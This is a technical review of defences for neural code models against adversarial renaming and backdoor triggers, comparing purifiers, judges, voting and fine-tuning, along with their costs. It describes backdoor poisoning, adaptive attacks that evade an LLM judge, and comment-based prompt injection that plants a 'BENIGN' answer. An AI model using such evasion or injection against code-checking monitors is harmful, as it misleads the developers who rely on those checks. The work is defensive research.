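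3. **Replace them one at a time.** A version of CodeBERT fills in each hidden name. If the victim's answer changes, CodeDenoise stops and returns the new answer. If only the victim's confidence in the old answer falls, CodeDenoise keeps the new name and moves on to the next one.

Tian, Chen and Zhang train the CodeBERT that supplies the names only on programs that the victim model classifies correctly, because a name can suit its context and still mislead the victim. CodeBERT without this training corrected noticeably fewer mistakes.

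Across 18 models, CodeDenoise corrected 21.91% of wrong answers. The researchers also compared it with fine-tuning, using half of the test data to fine-tune each model and the other half to evaluate both methods. On the second half, CodeDenoise corrected 22.39% of wrong answers, while fine-tuning corrected 9.55%. CodeDenoise also made 0.07% of right answers wrong.

When Tian, Chen and Zhang skipped the first step and cleaned every program in their defect-prediction data, the share of right answers that turned wrong rose from 0.28% to 13.32%. EP-Shield's false alarms also lead to needless rewriting, but the resulting harm has not been measured. The CodeDenoise figure probably overstates it, because CodeDenoise keeps trying new names until the model's answer changes, while EP-Shield rewrites a program once without checking the answer.

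These tests cover ordinary mistakes, not attacks, and the first step could easily miss an attack. If an attacker has changed one name out of ten, about nine in ten copies still contain the changed name. The model will then give most copies the same wrong label, unless changing almost any other name is enough to restore the right one. Some adversarial examples may be that fragile, since many attacks stop searching as soon as the label changes. CodeDenoise also needs the victim model's attention weights, which commercial services rarely provide.

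### Looking for backdoor triggers

*CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) purifies code to remove backdoor triggers, which can be renamed identifiers or pieces of dead code. It masks each identifier and statement in turn, runs the victim model, and records how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. One element should account for nearly all of the change if the program contains a trigger, while the changes should be more evenly spread in clean code.

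CodePurify measures this spread with entropy. If Iᵢ is the change in confidence from masking element i, then

Pᵢ = e^(Iᵢ) / (e^(I₁) + … + e^(Iₙ))

H = −(P₁ log P₁ + … + Pₙ log Pₙ)

If H falls below a threshold, CodePurify treats the element with the largest change as the trigger and has CodeBERT fill in a replacement.

The printed formula doesn't fit the paper's suggested default threshold of 0.1. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the exponentials can't differ much. Suppose masking the trigger changes the confidence by 0.68, as in the paper's example, and masking each of nine other elements changes it by 0.01. With natural logarithms, H is 2.27, barely below the 2.30 for ten equal changes. For any program with at least two elements, H is at least 0.58, so a threshold of 0.1 would never flag it. The code behind the experiments presumably calculates something else. Dividing each change by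 the total, for instance, would give a much clearer signal, with an H of 0.62 in this example.

Averaged over four attacks and two amounts of poisoned training data, the results, in percent, were:

| Task | Victim model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CodePurify | Clean score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 99.92 | 44.24 | 62.52 → 62.29 |
| | CodeT5 | 99.10 | 4.32 | 60.54 → 59.56 |
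| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 100 | 17.98 | 96.93 → 96.62 |
| | CodeT5 | 100 | 16.86 | 97.31 → 95.82 |
| Repair | CodeBERT | 99.53 | 2.39 | 83.29 → 83.14 |
| | CodeT5 | 98.97 | 2.56 | 83.59 → 83.45 |

The clean score is accuracy for detection and BLEU for repair. The 44.24% attack success rate probably includes mistakes unrelated to the backdoor, because an attack counts as successful whenever the model classifies a defective function as harmless. A detector with 62% accuracy makes that mistake fairly often even without a trigger.

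CodePurify might also detect some adversarial renamings, since its masking resembles the step WIR-Random uses to find the most influential names. But attacks often change several names, which could spread the effect over many elements, as in clean code. CodePurify also replaces only one element.

*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied *natural backdoors*, which are names that work like triggers although nobody planted them. A name can become one when it often occurs with one label in ordinary training data. The paper found natural backdoors to be common across 44 scenarios, and some also worked on other models fine-tuned on the same data. They were weaker than planted triggers, but the model's internal representations of programs containing them were hard to distinguish from those of clean code.

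Chen, Sun and colleagues tested defences applied before, during and after training. The only one that worked consistently was *unlearning*, which trains a model to stop responding to a trigger once someone has found it. This result suggests that CodePurify may also be unreliable, since it needs the trigger to stand out from the surrounding code.

*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) presents EliBadCode, an unlearning method that reconstructs a likely trigger from the model's behaviour, then trains the model to ignore it. On defect detection, EliBadCode reduced the success rate of an advanced planted backdoor from 99.76% to 2.64%, while accuracy fell by 0.01%. In principle, unlearning could also teach a model to ignore a reusable adversarial name, but an attacker could then search for another.

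### Stripping comments and directives

The simplest way to clean an input is to delete text that never runs. Sun and colleagues removed comments and preprocessor directives before passing the code to the detector. This stopped all attacks that used comments, macros or `#ifdef` blocks, but did nothing against renaming or dead code inside an `if (0)` branch.

It also changed the results for code that nobody had attacked. Llama 3.1 8B detected 1,685 vulnerable functions after the cleaning, up 8.6% from 1,552. Sun and colleagues don't report whether the model also flagged more harmless functions, so the increase may not be an improvement. About 57% of the functions contained comments and 12.8% contained directives, so the method alters a large share of ordinary inputs.

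Some of the deleted text may also matter. If a `#define` line sets the size of an array to 16, a detector can't determine whether the array is too small without that line. Running the preprocessor instead of deleting such lines would put the 16 into the code and remove inactive blocks, but this requires the project's header files and settings.

### Training on attacked code

*Adversarial fine-tuning* changes the victim model itself by training it further on attacked programs with their correct labels. With L as the victim's error and λ as the weight of the attacked programs, a typical objective is to minimise the average of

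L(f(x), y) + λ L(f(x_adv), y)

The first term preserves performance on ordinary code, and the second rewards the model for giving the right answer despite the attack. After training, the model runs exactly as before.

How well adversarial fine-tuning works depends heavily on the test. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples from their attack, Strike, in which a language model edits a program's structure before the attack renames its identifiers. The models then did better on examples from several attacks, without doing worse on unmodified programs. But the test used a fixed set of attack examples, so it didn't include an attacker who searches for new weaknesses in the fine-tuned models.

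Sun and colleagues did include one. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all five of their attack variants, then searched for new strings using the retrained model:

| Attack variant | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | 42.01% | 0.16% |
| `#ifdef` | 99.03% | 0.00% |
| Macro | 65.46% | 16.91% |
| Dead code | 86.66% | 68.20% |
| Renaming | 43.49% | 89.56% |

Complete resistance to all five variants rose from 0.13% to 3.88%, or from two functions to about 48. But the model's detection rate on unattacked code fell from 31.04% to 24.72%, so it missed 316 vulnerable functions that it had detected before. On this test set, the training removed far more detections than it protected.

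The increase for renaming is too large to be explained by chance variation between searches. Three searches on the original model had an average success rate of 31.1%, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. Possibly, a model can learn to ignore comments and inactive blocks altogether, but it can't ignore names in the same way and may even give them more weight after the training. The retrained model also called code vulnerable less often, so its remaining detections may have been easier to overturn.

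Other methods train on a wider range of changes. RoPGen automatically varies the coding style of its training programs, while SPACE looks for the most harmful changes in the vectors that represent the code. Han and colleagues tested both on CodeBERT. On defect detection, RoPGen roughly halved the average attack success rate, from 42.43% to 21.77%, and SPACE reduced it to 27.29%. Both slightly improved accuracy on unattacked code. On clone detection, the rate fell from 21.51% to 12.47% with SPACE and about 5.5% with RoPGen. (The paper gives RoPGen's average as 3.52%, which doesn't match its own figures for the three attacks.)

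### Voting over random renamings

*Randomised smoothing* runs the unchanged victim model on many randomly altered copies of a program and returns the most common answer. An adversarial name may work only in a particular context, so random changes could disrupt the attack.

Sun and colleagues made five copies of each program and renamed up to two random identifiers in each. They tested this against names optimised on the victim model itself:

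| Victim model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, voting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.49% | 34.57% | 8.9 points |
| CodeAstra | 85.41% | 82.71% | 2.7 points |
| StarCoder2-15B | 16.27% | 14.63% | 1.6 points |

ENBECOME, the defence from Han and colleagues, uses the same idea but makes 100 copies and alters about 90% of the identifiers in each. It inserts, replaces or deletes random characters, so that `env` might become `enQv` or `nv`. Against the ALERT attack on defect detection, the results were:

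| Victim model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ENBECOME | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 46.80% | 8.74% | 61.86% → 62.15% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 79.11% | 25.46% | 64.31% → 63.10% |
| CodeT5 | 77.88% | 13.32% | 64.20% → 63.61% |
| StarCoder | 86.54% | 30.04% | 50.14% → 49.01% |
| CodeLlama | 68.74% | 28.65% | 48.16% → 45.75% |

Clean accuracy changed little, but StarCoder and CodeLlama were right only about half the time to begin with. Attacks on CodeBERT succeeded about as often with 10,000 copies as with 100 or 1,000.

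Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how often the copies disturb the attacker's name. Suppose a program has ten identifiers, one of which the attacker chose. If a copy renames two at random, the chance that it replaces the attacker's name is 20%. Assume that the victim answers correctly only when this happens. At least three of the five copies then have to replace the name, and the chance of that is

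10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

If each copy alters nine of the ten identifiers, about 90 of the 100 copies change the attacker's name, and the right answer almost always wins the vote.

The attacks differ too. ALERT searches for names for one program at a time and can stop as soon as the label flips, so the wrong label may score only slightly higher than the correct one. Sun and colleagues optimised one name to work in ten different functions, which favours names whose effect doesn't depend on nearby identifiers. Larger victim models don't seem to be the main reason for the difference in results, because ENBECOME also worked fairly well on StarCoder and CodeLlama. Testing ENBECOME's 100 copies against Sun and colleagues' optimised names would show how much of the difference comes from the attack.

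### A bound on successful attacks

Han and colleagues also claim to calculate, for each program, how many identifiers an attacker can change without any chance of success. They call this number the *certified radius*. Let:

- h be the number of identifiers in the program,
- k the number that each random copy keeps unchanged,
- r the number that the attacker may change,
- p the probability that the victim model gives the right answer on a random copy.

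The proof assumes that a copy completely hides the names it doesn't keep. If it hides all of the attacker's names, it is identical to the corresponding copy of the original program, so the victim gives the same answer. The attacker can influence only copies that keep at least one changed name. The share of such copies is

β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Han and colleagues then conclude that the vote stays right if

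p_low − β × p_high > 0.5

Here p_low and p_high are the lower and upper estimates of p from the 100 copies, with an error probability of 0.1%. ENBECOME increases r one step at a time until the condition fails.

Suppose a program has ten identifiers, each copy keeps one, and the victim is right on all 100 copies. Then p_low is 0.933, p_high is almost 1 and β is r/10. The left side is about 0.533 at r = 4, which meets the condition, and 0.433 at r = 5, which does not, so the certified radius is 4.

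The average radius was 1.63 for defect detection, where programs averaged 6.55 identifiers, and 2.39 for clone detection, where they averaged 8.20. Even if the bound is valid, many attacks, including RNNS, MHM and ALERT in Zhang and colleagues' tests, change more names than this. Sun and colleagues' attack changes only one variable, so it would fall within the average radius.

However, the proof doesn't apply to the version of ENBECOME that Han and colleagues tested. The proof's central step fails because that version changes characters in names instead of hiding them. If `user_input` becomes `user_iput` and `fixed_title` becomes `fixed_tiQtle`, the two copies still differ, and the victim can give them different answers.

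A smaller error is that multiplying β by p_high assumes the victim's chance of being right doesn't depend on which names a copy keeps, though it may well. Subtracting β alone would avoid this assumption and barely change the radius when nearly all copies agree. Han and colleagues acknowledge using theoretical approximations but expect only minor inaccuracies. That may be true of this error, but the first one removes the guarantee.

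The paper is also inconsistent about whether k counts the names a copy keeps or the names it alters. The proof and the published radii work only if k counts the names kept. If k counted the altered names and a copy altered nine out of ten, β would already be 0.9 for r = 1, and the program could not have a radius above zero.

Hiding names would repair the proof, and the guarantee would become stronger as the copies kept fewer names. If they kept none, β would be zero for every r, and no renaming could change the answer. UniCode's first stage hides names this way, by replacing them with placeholders. But names contain useful information, so a defender who wants a guarantee has to decide how much of it to give up.

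A certified radius also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same within that radius, and that answer may be wrong. Han and colleagues use the true label to exclude programs that the model gets wrong, but a deployed system doesn't have that label.

### Asking the model to defend itself

A defender usually can't retrain a large commercial model or read its attention weights, but can change the prompt, for example by adding a warning about misleading names. The defender can also split the work into two calls, one to restore readable code and one to answer the question.

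The evidence so far is mostly discouraging. Warnings weren't enough in experiments by Shen and colleagues and by Guzmán Lorenzo. In experiments by Wen, Guo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse overall when the code was restored first. None of these experiments used names that an attacker had optimised against the model and its defensive prompt.

Another weakness is that the model receives the defender's instructions and the attacker's code as one text. In a side test, Sun and colleagues added a comment containing a finished answer with the label "BENIGN", which worked in 55% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. An attacker could use a similar comment to contradict a warning about names.

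It seems better to have an ordinary program replace the names with placeholders before the model receives the code. This doesn't rely on the model following an instruction, and the model needs no retraining. In Shen and colleagues' study, placeholders barely affected the stronger models when they chose between two descriptions of a program, but made summaries worse.

### The defences side by side

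In this table, h is the number of identifiers in a program and s is the number of statements. "Retraining" refers only to the victim model.

| Defence | Needs retraining | Needs attack examples | Model calls per input | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP-Shield | no | yes, to train the judge and purifier | 2, or 3 if flagged | none |
| UniCode | yes | no | 2 | against pure renaming, if the language model always gives the same code the same names |
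| CodeDenoise | no | no | 1 + h, plus up to 2h if flagged | none |
| CodePurify | no | no | 1 + h + s, plus 2 if flagged | none |
| Stripping comments and directives | no | no | 1 | only against changes to the deleted text |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | yes | yes | 1 | none |
| Voting, as in Sun and colleagues | no | no | 5 | none |
| ENBECOME | no | no | 100 | claimed, but the proof requires hidden names |
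| Defensive prompt | no | optional | 1 or 2 | none |

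## What if the attacker knows about the judge?

In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker uses knowledge of how a defence works to look for inputs it handles badly. A defence that stops every older attack can still fail against the first one designed to defeat it. When Sun and colleagues searched for a new name after adversarial fine-tuning, renaming worked about twice as often as before the training.

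Mu and colleagues didn't test EP-Shield against adaptive attacks. They used each attack, including RNNS, to find names that mislead an unprotected victim model, then ran EP-Shield on the renamed code. The published success rates therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the judge or don't respond to it.

### What the attacker has to achieve

Let f be the victim model, S(x) the naturalness score of program x, and p(x) the purified version. If the judge flags scores of 1 and 2, the victim model reads

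D(x) = x if S(x) > 2

D(x) = p(x) if S(x) ≤ 2

Without a defence, the attacker needs a program for which f(x_adv) ≠ y, where y is the right answer. With EP-Shield in place, the attacker needs

f(D(x_adv)) ≠ y

An attacker who knows about the judge can look for misleading names that score at least 3. The purifier then never receives the program, so its quality doesn't matter. The attacker can also let the judge flag the program and hope that the purified version is still misleading. That looks harder, because the purifier usually replaces the names that mislead the model.

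The first approach could work because the judge detects unnatural names, and a natural name can still be false. The Face/Off tests misled models with names taken from real programs, without searching for the most harmful ones. An attacker who searched and kept only high-scoring names might therefore mislead the victim model and pass the judge. Mu and colleagues themselves propose the score as a new constraint for identifier substitution attacks, and any attack that satisfies it will by definition get past their judge.

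The attacker may not need to know much about the judge. Many black-box attacks try a name, check the model's answer and keep the names that work. If such an attack queries the whole defended system, it adapts to the judge automatically, because when purification succeeds, the model answers correctly and the search drops that name. Mu and colleagues also published their prompts and named the base model, which would help an attacker build a substitute judge for testing names privately. The substitute wouldn't always match the real judge, though. Even GPT-4 and the judge trained on its scores gave the same score to only 45% of ALERT's examples and 51% of Beam-Attack's.

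### Would the judge notice a false name?

The judge must also assess whether a name fits its role. If it interprets the C function from the first section correctly, it should give `fixed_title` a lower score as a name for text that a user typed.

However, the same score also covers whether the name looks ordinary, and the prompt doesn't specify how to weigh the two. If the judge gave `fixed_title` a 5 for looking ordinary and a 1 for fitting its role, the average would be 3, which is high enough to pass. The published examples don't show whether this happens in practice. GPT-4 gave a 2 to the program in which `copy` became `create`, but that program also contained the non-word `swapBlace`, so we don't know what score `create` would have received by itself.

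The judge is also a code language model, so it may rely too much on names, just as the victim model does. To recognise that a name is false, it has to work out the variable's role from the rest of the code, including other names. If an attacker changes several names so that they fit together, the judge has less evidence that any of them is false.

Much therefore depends on whether the judge understands code better than the victim model. EP-Shield's judge probably understands it better than CodeBERT does, but it may have no such advantage over a large current model. (A large model may also be harder to mislead in the first place, so this doesn't mean that attacks on it would succeed more often.)

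### How much would natural names cost the attacker?

The judge may still be useful even if some attacks get past it, because an attacker who has to avoid low-scoring names has fewer choices, and many of the excluded names may be among the most effective. The RNNS attack, for example, succeeded less often when new names had to be similar to the old ones and close to them in length, though such names aren't necessarily natural.

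The published scores allow a more direct estimate. Multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of its successful examples that score at least 3 gives the share of programs on which it already misleads the victim model and passes the judge. With PLBART as the victim, the results, in percent, are:

| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 46.11 → 0.2 | 31.57 → 0.1 | 91.80 → 2.3 |
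| WIR-Random | 34.67 → 0.3 | 21.51 → 0.1 | 64.86 → 1.9 |
| ALERT | 10.45 → 0.9 | 15.21 → 1.6 | 59.43 → 17.8 |
| Beam-Attack | 15.47 → 2.1 | 12.27 → 2.9 | 65.34 → 30.7 |

The first number in each cell is the ordinary success rate, and the second counts only examples that pass. For the two detection tasks, the second number is almost zero. This is good evidence that the judge would greatly weaken these attacks if the attackers didn't change them. For summarisation, an unchanged Beam-Attack would still spoil nearly a third of the summaries.

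An adaptive attacker should do at least as well as the second number, because they could always use the existing attack. They would probably do better, because existing attacks usually stop at the first name that works, even if a more natural one would also work. The ordinary success rate is a rough upper limit, since the judge can only remove options. For MHM on vulnerability detection, the range is 0.1% to about 32%, which is too wide to be very useful. The lower numbers may also be too low, because GPT-4 could compare each program with its original.

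Narrowing the range requires an experiment with four parts:

- **The same attacks against the whole system.** Each attack would run once against the victim model alone and once against the victim model with EP-Shield, on the same programs and with the same number of queries. The difference in success rates is what the defence costs the attacker.
- **A realistic judge.** The judge would receive only the submitted program, as it would in use.
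- **Several thresholds.** The experiment would report both successful attacks and false alarms at each threshold.
- **A random filter for comparison.** This filter would reject as many candidate names as the judge does, but at random. If attacks do just as badly with the random filter, the judge helps only by reducing the number of choices. If they do worse with the judge, natural names really are less misleading.

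Having programmers check the names in successful attacks would also help. If they spot false names that the judge missed, a better judge could fix the problem. If they find nothing wrong with the names either, judging naturalness won't be enough.

### Edits outside the purifier's remit

An attacker who knows the purifier's instructions could leave names alone and change other parts of the code. The purifier's prompt limits it to changing identifiers, so comments, dead code and the structure of the program should come out unchanged. The judge's prompt also covers only the replaced names. Attacks through comments and dead code were often more effective than renaming against the detectors that Sun and colleagues tested, and EP-Shield isn't designed to stop them.

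Sun and colleagues describe EP-Shield as complementary to their work and suggest purification as one part of a combined defence, but they don't test it. They also acknowledge that their optimised names often look unnatural, and that they report success rates assuming nobody screens the code for odd names first. EP-Shield's judge might therefore catch many of those names.

Mixed attacks are harder to assess. If an attack renames a variable and rewrites a loop, the purifier can undo only the renaming. Whether that restores the right answer depends on how much each change contributed to the error.

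Letting the purifier rewrite more than names could help against such attacks, but it would make bugs more likely and the rewrites harder to check.

### Rewriting code with equivalent patterns

*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, from December 2025, tested how well language models remove changes that look like ordinary code. The researchers planted triggers in training data, using rare but valid ways of writing something, such as `i+=1` in place of `i++`, or a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop. These attacks often had success rates above 90%.

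The researchers then asked ten language models to rewrite programs containing triggers in a standard style, and counted how often this disrupted the trigger. They compared the equivalent patterns with three older kinds of trigger: names chosen by an adversarial search (AFRAIDOOR), short strings added to existing names, and dead code.

| Trigger | Lowest of ten models | Average | Highest of ten models |
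|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially chosen names | 92.00% | 97.40% | 100% |
| Strings added to names | 78.00% | 95.10% | 99.00% |
| Dead code | 93.00% | 98.60% | 100% |
| Equivalent patterns | 48.17% | 63.45% | 76.67% |

The paper's table shows that Qwen2.5-14B was the least effective model against equivalent patterns, at 48.17%, and Llama 3 70B was the most effective, at 76.67%. The paper's text mistakenly calls Qwen2.5-14B the most effective, and an earlier section repeated this mistake. There was no clear relationship between a model's size and its results.

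The high rates for the two name-based triggers are encouraging for EP-Shield because they suggest that language models readily replace suspicious names. The lower rate for equivalent patterns probably overstates how well EP-Shield would do, because these ten models could rewrite the whole program. A purifier that changes only names would leave a loop the attacker had rewritten unchanged.

These numbers don't apply directly to adversarial examples, because a model trained on clean data may not react to the same loop, and disrupting a trigger is easier than restoring a right answer.

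The paper also tested removing only part of a trigger. One CodeBERT model had learned a trigger made of two patterns, and the attack succeeded 81.34% of the time on average. Removing the first pattern lowered the success rate only to 79.61%, while removing the second lowered it to 26.50%. A purifier that undoes only the renaming in a mixed attack could similarly remove most of the attack's effect or hardly any of it.

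Fixed style rules have a related weakness, because an attacker who knows them can choose a trigger that they don't cover, or even one that they require. With 5% of the training data poisoned, one trigger worked 89.09% of the time. A rule that replaced it with another pattern of the same type reduced this to 7.15%, but a rule about a different type of pattern left it at 88.95%. When a rule happened to require the trigger itself, the rate rose to 99.23%.

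People also had trouble with these patterns. Two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds looked for poisoned programs, and each group decided by majority vote. The groups found 92% and 100% of the dead-code triggers, but only 42% and 50% of the equivalent patterns. A judge extended to cover code structure might therefore still miss these patterns if it learned from human opinions of what looks natural.

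### Manipulating the judge

The judge reads text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can try to influence its score directly. In a side test by Sun and colleagues, a comment containing the desired answer worked on detectors in 55% to 99% of cases. They left this attack out of their main threat model because it exploits how a model handles its output format rather than how it understands code.

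They tested detectors, not naturalness judges, so these rates don't apply to EP-Shield. But EP-Shield's judge resembles those detectors in the ways that matter here, because it reads a complete program and then writes an analysis and a score in a fixed format. Fine-tuning could make it less responsive to text inside the program. However, the attacks in its training data only renamed identifiers, so it had little chance to learn to ignore a comment about its own score.

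A manipulated score would do more harm than an ordinary mistake by the judge, because the attacker could use very strange names, which tend to be the most effective, and the victim model would receive them unchanged. The purifier reads the same text, so a comment might influence its rewrite too.

Removing comments from the judge's copy of the program would help. The judge only has to rate names, so it should lose little accuracy, though some comments explain what a variable is for. The attacker could still put instructions in names and string literals. A name long enough to contain instructions would probably look unnatural, but a string can contain almost anything.

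He and colleagues list the lack of research on such attacks among the main gaps in work on software engineering judges. They write that existing studies, such as the RobustJudge framework, have concentrated on overt attacks like prompt injection, which simple input cleaning can often stop. They see more danger in subtle changes that preserve what the code does, such as deliberately confusing variable names. They call for tests that search automatically for inputs a judge gets wrong, and for tests of judges whose training data contains backdoors.

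They also suggest training judges on successful attacks, or on pairs of attacked and purified code. Mu and colleagues already have such pairs, but from attacks that weren't designed to get past the judge. Training on examples that got past an earlier version of the judge would be more useful, though each new version would need to be tested against a new search for attacks.

Research on the judges' ordinary biases is also at an early stage. The March 2025 edition of He and colleagues' review found no thorough study of bias in judges used in software engineering, but the October update cited work on judges that prefer their own output. An adaptive test should therefore include names generated by the model used as the judge.

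### Experience with images and text

Purification has a longer history in image recognition, where a purifier removes small, harmful changes to pixels before a classifier processes the image. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the standard attack on the classifier alone as easy to defend against. They instead optimised their attack through a purifier and the classifier together, averaging over the purifier's random choices. They then tested the resulting images, unchanged, on other purifiers.

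The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion (a method that adds noise to an image and then removes it). It changed no pixel value by more than 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker had no access to the other purifiers, but the classifier behind them stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that the attack works against a completely unknown system.

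If purifiers for code share weaknesses in the same way, keeping EP-Shield's exact weights secret would offer limited protection, because an attacker could practise on a similar model. But code differs from images in an important way, because names can't change in tiny steps as pixel values can. EP-Shield also has a judge that decides which programs to purify, and Wang and colleagues don't expect detectors to share weaknesses as purifiers do.

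There is less evidence for text. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) argue that researchers could adapt image techniques to text, including ones that optimise an attack through a purifier. They propose these techniques for future attacks but do not measure how well such attacks would work on code.

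## What does judging and rewriting cost?

EP-Shield's judge checks every program before it reaches the victim model, even if attacks are rare. The defender therefore pays to run the judge on every input, and each run adds delay. Mu and colleagues give only one cost figure, $18.

### Where the $18 comes from

The $18 is the price of using GPT-4 in EP-Shield's place while ALERT attacks CodeBERT on clone detection. ALERT sends more than 2,000 queries per program, each program has about 300 tokens, and GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens:

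2,000 × 300 × $0.03 / 1,000 = $18

This is what a defender would pay to check every version of one program that a single attacker tries. Checking an ordinary program, which is submitted only once, would cost $0.009 on the same terms.

The total depends heavily on the attack. WIR-Random averaged 213 queries per program in Du and colleagues' study, which would cost about $1.90. Tian and colleagues found that CODA needed about 79% fewer calls than ALERT, which would reduce the $18 to about $4.

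The price per token is also questionable. OpenAI's September 2026 *Pricing* page lists GPT-4 Turbo, the family that the paper's GPT-4 version belongs to, at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The paper's $0.03 per 1,000 tokens matches the output price, but most of a judge's tokens are input. The calculation also leaves out the judge's instructions and its written analysis. These errors nearly cancel out, since judging 2,000 versions costs $21 at GPT-4 Turbo prices with the token counts in the next table.

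Mu and colleagues say EP-Shield is far cheaper than GPT-4, but they don't report the speed, hardware or running cost of their 7-billion-parameter model.

### A million functions at November 2026 prices

Estimating the current cost requires token counts and prices. Based on the length of the printed prompts, the judge's instructions take about 450 tokens and the purifier's about 300. The estimate here assumes that a function has 300 tokens, the judge writes a 100-token analysis, and the purifier outputs the whole function again.

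Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) lists OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens on 10 November. A week later, OpenAI launched a larger model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs $2 and $10 for the same amounts, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*.

| Call | Input tokens | Output tokens | Million functions, GPT-6 Luna | Million functions, GPT-6.2 Sol |
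|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 750 | 100 | $125 | $2,500 |
| Purifier | 600 | 300 | $210 | $4,200 |

If attacks are rare, the judge mostly flags clean code. At its false-alarm rate for vulnerability detection, 3.91%, the whole system costs

$125 + 0.0391 × $210 = $133

on Luna, or about a hundredth of a cent per function. An attacker's 2,000 queries would cost at most 67 cents, even if the judge flagged every one.

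These estimates go out of date quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) gives Luna's price as $1 and $6 in June 2026, when the same million functions would have cost about $1,440. The estimates also assume the model doesn't reason at length before it answers. Providers bill reasoning tokens as output, so 1,000 of them per judgement would add $500 on Luna.

Running a 7B model locally can cost more than using Luna. Suppose a graphics processor costs $2 an hour and handles n functions per second. A million functions then cost about $556 / n, so matching Luna's $133 requires at least 4.2 functions per second. That seems achievable if the processor handles many functions at once. But the processor costs $48 a day even when it's idle, which would pay for about 360,000 functions on Luna. A team that checks fewer functions than that per day would save money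 with Luna, as long as it can send its code to OpenAI.

### When does the judge save money?

A defender could skip the judge and rewrite everything. Let c_j be the cost of judging a function, c_p the cost of purifying it, and q the share of functions that the judge flags. The judge saves money if

c_j + q × c_p < c_p

or q < 1 − c_j / c_p. With the prices above, the limit is 1 − 125/210, or about 40%.

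When attacks are rare, q is close to the false-alarm rate. At thresholds 2 and 3, EP-Shield's judge flags between 4% and 17% of clean programs, well below the limit. At threshold 4 it flags more than 60%, so rewriting everything would be cheaper. Judging also wastes money during an attack like ALERT's, because the judge flags most of the altered versions and the purifier has to rewrite them anyway.

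The limit depends on how much each model writes, since output costs five times as much as input:

- **Longer analysis:** if the judge writes more than 270 tokens, it costs more than the purifier and can't save money at any false-alarm rate.
- **Score only:** if the judge skips the analysis and writes about five tokens, the limit rises to 63%, though its scores may get worse.
- **Function length:** below about 130 tokens, a function costs less to rewrite than to judge. At 1,000 tokens, the limit is 69%.
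- **Names only:** if the purifier returns just a list of new names, at about 60 tokens, purifying a million functions costs $90, less than the $125 for judging them.

When the rewriter outputs only names, cost is no longer a reason to use a judge. The remaining reason is to avoid rewriting most clean programs, since a rewrite might make the victim model answer incorrectly.

UniCode, which rewrites everything, also requires retraining the victim model. The *UNICODE* release has users supply their own key for a paid language-model service, but gives no cost or time per input.

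### Running the victim many times

A third policy needs no judge or purifier. ENBECOME runs the victim model on 100 randomly renamed copies and takes a vote. Han and colleagues measured its speed, which makes it one of the few defences here with published timings:

| Task | Defence | Preparation | Victim model's time per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | SPACE | 2,240 s | 0.015 s |
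| | RoPGen | 141,010 s | 0.010 s |
| | ENBECOME | 1,328 s | 0.724 s |
| Clone detection | SPACE | 10,268 s | 0.016 s |
| | RoPGen | 342,545 s | 0.014 s |
| | ENBECOME | 1,365 s | 1.535 s |

SPACE and RoPGen prepare by training the victim model once, while ENBECOME has to make renamed copies of every new program. Making the copies took about 1.3 seconds per program on the test set of 1,000 programs. Han and colleagues count ENBECOME's short preparation as a saving of up to 95 hours compared with RoPGen, but that saving shrinks with each new program.

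That brings the total to about 2.05 seconds per program for defect detection and 2.9 seconds for clone detection. The paper says the average stays under two seconds, but this is true only if the time for making copies is left out. On defect detection, RoPGen takes 39 hours to train, so it takes less total time than judging and rewriting only after about 69,000 programs.

At the assumed $2 an hour, the policies compare as follows for a million functions:

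| Policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Judge all on Luna, rewrite the 3.91% flagged | $133 |
| Rewrite all on Luna | $210 |
| Vote over 100 copies, victim model's time only | $402 |
| Vote over 100 copies, including making them | $1,140 |

Voting looks surprisingly slow for such a small victim model, but these times could probably be reduced. Making the copies is simple text editing that doesn't need a graphics processor, and a better program could do it much faster. Voting over five copies would take far less time, but Sun and colleagues found that it barely reduced the success of optimised names. Voting suits small victims best, because each of the 100 runs takes much more computation when the victim is a large model.

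### Delay, caching and cheap filters

Nobody seems to have published EP-Shield's latency, the time it adds to each request. It must be much longer than CodeBERT's hundredth of a second, because the judge and the purifier write their output one token at a time. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, the judge's analysis takes one second and a rewrite takes three more. That delay is fine for an overnight scan but noticeable in a code editor. An overnight scan can also be cheaper, since OpenAI charges half price for most models on its September price list if the work can wait.

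Providers charge less for text they have recently processed. On Luna, cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, which would cut the judge's cost from $125 to about $85 if OpenAI caches instructions this short. The saving is limited because the code is new each time. By contrast, Woolf reports that cached text accounts for 96% to 99% of spending on coding agents, which resend the whole conversation at every turn.

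A defender can also store the judge's results, so a project that scans its code every night would only need to judge new and edited functions. Storing results by exact text doesn't help during an attack, because every version has different names.

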